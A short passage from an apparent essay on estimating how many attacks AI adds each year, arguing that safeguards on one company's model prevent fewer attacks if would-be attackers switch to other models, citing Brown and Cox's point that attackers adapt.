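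This is a good reason to publish the factors, but not to trust their product, and it does not answer Brown and Cox's point that attackers adapt. In the repaired estimate, AI adds 0.03 attacks a year. Perfect safeguards on one company's model would prevent all 0.03 if none of the plotters who would have used it switched to another model, but only 0.01 if two-thirds of them switched to an equally useful one. Writing out the estimate at least lets a critic challenge the assumption that nobody switches.
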